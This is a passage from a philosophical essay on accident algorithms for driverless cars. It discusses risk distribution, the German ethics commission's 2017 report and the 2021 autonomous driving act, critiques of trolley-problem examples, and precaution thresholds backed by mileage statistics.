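One could therefore compare people's complaints one at a time and avoid the option to which somebody has the strongest objection. This protects the owner in the 1-in-20 case. But it also protects the owner at Lin's original odds, where the cliff adds two thirds to the owner's risk and the crash adds only one third to each child's, so the car would hit the bus, with ten expected deaths. A right against imposed risk also can't be absolute, because every ordinary car journey puts some pedestrian in slight danger. The number of people at risk has to count at some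 point, but it is hard to say where.

Schäffner (2024), in *Unfallalgorithmen*, treats accident software as a problem of distributing risk. She describes accident dilemmas as conflicts between individuals' legitimate interests, which touch their basic rights. One of her central questions is when it is permissible and fair to transfer a risk from one person to another. She calls the dilemmas unsolvable, meaning that they have no obvious and unique solution. People can still decide them for good reasons, but the reasons for the rejected option remain valid. This view is close to Ross's account of overridden duties and to Zoglauer's remark about clean hands.

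One argument would reconcile adding up lives with the interests of each individual. In it, six people know that a car will one day threaten five of them and could swerve into the sixth, but they don't know who will stand where. Each has a one-in-six chance of dying if the rule is that the car always swerves, and a five-in-six chance if the rule is that it never does. All six, including the one who will be killed, therefore have reason to want the car to swerve.

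The ethics commission that the German transport ministry set up in 2016 used a version of this argument. In its 2017 report, the commission forbade offsetting victims against one another but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, because it can lower everyone's risk before anyone knows who the victims will be. The commission added that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not.

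But the Aviation Security Act was also a general rule that parliament passed before anyone knew who would be on the plane, and the court still struck it down. A defender of the commission needs another difference. Perhaps it is that a minister would be ordering the deaths of particular people on a particular flight, whereas no one gives such an order when a car swerves. This difference is real, but the cyclist's family may not accept it as a justification.

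The argument also assumes that everyone is equally likely to be in each position. People who usually cycle alone would more often be the one person than among the five, so a car programmed to save the greater number would regularly shift danger onto them. Their overall risk might still fall if the cars were much safer than human drivers, but they could reasonably ask why it should fall less than everyone else's.

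### The German rule of 2021

Germany's 2021 autonomous driving act requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the vehicle can't avoid harming one thing or another, the system must consider how important each is and give human life the highest priority. If the vehicle can't avoid endangering one human life or another, the system must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

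So a car should hit a parked van rather than a child, but if it must endanger either an eight-year-old or an eighty-year-old, the decision may not depend on their ages. The ban fits the premise that every human life has equal worth. But the act leaves open whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting five, since the size of a group is not a personal characteristic of its members.

Probabilities make the rule less clear. The engineer Noah Goodall discusses a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so minimising expected deaths means hitting the rider who took more care. It's unclear whether wearing a helmet counts as a personal characteristic. Even the priority of life over property needs some limit, because a car programmed to accept any amount of property damage to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of death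 could never drive.

### Whether tram cases mislead

Some critics think the whole discussion has the wrong starting point. Matzner (2019), in *Autonome Trolleys und andere Probleme*, points out that Foot took it for granted that the tram driver should turn. She wanted to know why a judge may not likewise have an innocent man executed to stop a mob from killing five people. She compared the two cases to find the moral difference between them, and never offered the tram case as a model for traffic rules.

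The tram cases also assume a vehicle that recognises an unavoidable accident while still under control, which Matzner doubts is common. By the time a collision is certain, the car may already be braking as hard as it can, and the shorter the distance, the more likely it is to skid if it steers. A car would need software trained to drive deliberately onto a pavement or into a wall, and that software would be dangerous whenever it activated by mistake.

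An example with invented figures illustrates how serious this could be. Suppose that a real dilemma occurs once in 100 million journeys and that the software falsely detects one once in 10 million. It would then make ten needless emergency swerves for every justified one. Even if each justified swerve saved four lives, the feature would kill more people than it saved if needless swerves killed more than 0.4 people each on average.

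Lin defends strange examples by comparing them to experiments. Researchers have sent spiders into space to see how weightlessness affects their webs, and the experiment is not flawed just because spiders don't live there. This is a good defence of the examples as tests of principles, but it does not show that engineers should spend their time on the cliff example. Matzner argues that attention to such cases distracts from overall safety, liability, data and road design. Zoglauer had observed in 2013 that invented cases greatly simplify the circumstances, and that the tram case ignores them altogether.

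The principles matter more in ordinary driving than in dilemmas. A car overtaking a cyclist while a lorry approaches has to leave some distance on each side. If it moves twenty centimetres away from the lorry, it makes its passenger slightly safer and the cyclist slightly less safe. A fleet repeats this manoeuvre millions of times, so the chosen distance will help determine who dies.

### Technology assessment and precaution

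Decisions about whole fleets belong to technology assessment, a field Zoglauer has written about. He has no known position on precaution or on a threshold of acceptable risk for autonomous systems.

The German ethics commission held that approving automated vehicles is justifiable only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, a threshold it called a positive balance of risks. It added that introducing them may even be morally required if they could prevent enough harm.

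A positive balance can still leave some people worse off. Suppose human drivers in a country cause 1,000 deaths a year, 800 among people in cars and 200 among pedestrians. Automated vehicles reduce the total to 700, with 400 deaths in cars and 300 among pedestrians. Total deaths fall, but pedestrian deaths rise by half. If pedestrians have a right not to bear extra risk for the benefit of people in cars, the threshold has to apply to each group as well as to the total.

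Precaution means limiting an activity that might cause serious harm before anyone has proved that it does. Applied strictly, it would keep driverless cars off public roads until their makers had shown them to be safe. Showing this would take a lot of driving because deaths per mile are rare. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, a fleet that was no safer would have roughly a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without a death (e^−3 ≈ 0.05). A maker would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. Simulations and records of minor crashes can supply earlier evidence, but they can't fully replace those miles.

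Waiting is also dangerous, because human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. A cautious regulator can reduce both dangers by starting with a few vehicles in limited areas and expanding as the evidence improves. The German act makes this possible through its approved operating areas. People who live in the first of those areas bear more of the early risk than anyone else, and most will not have agreed to it.
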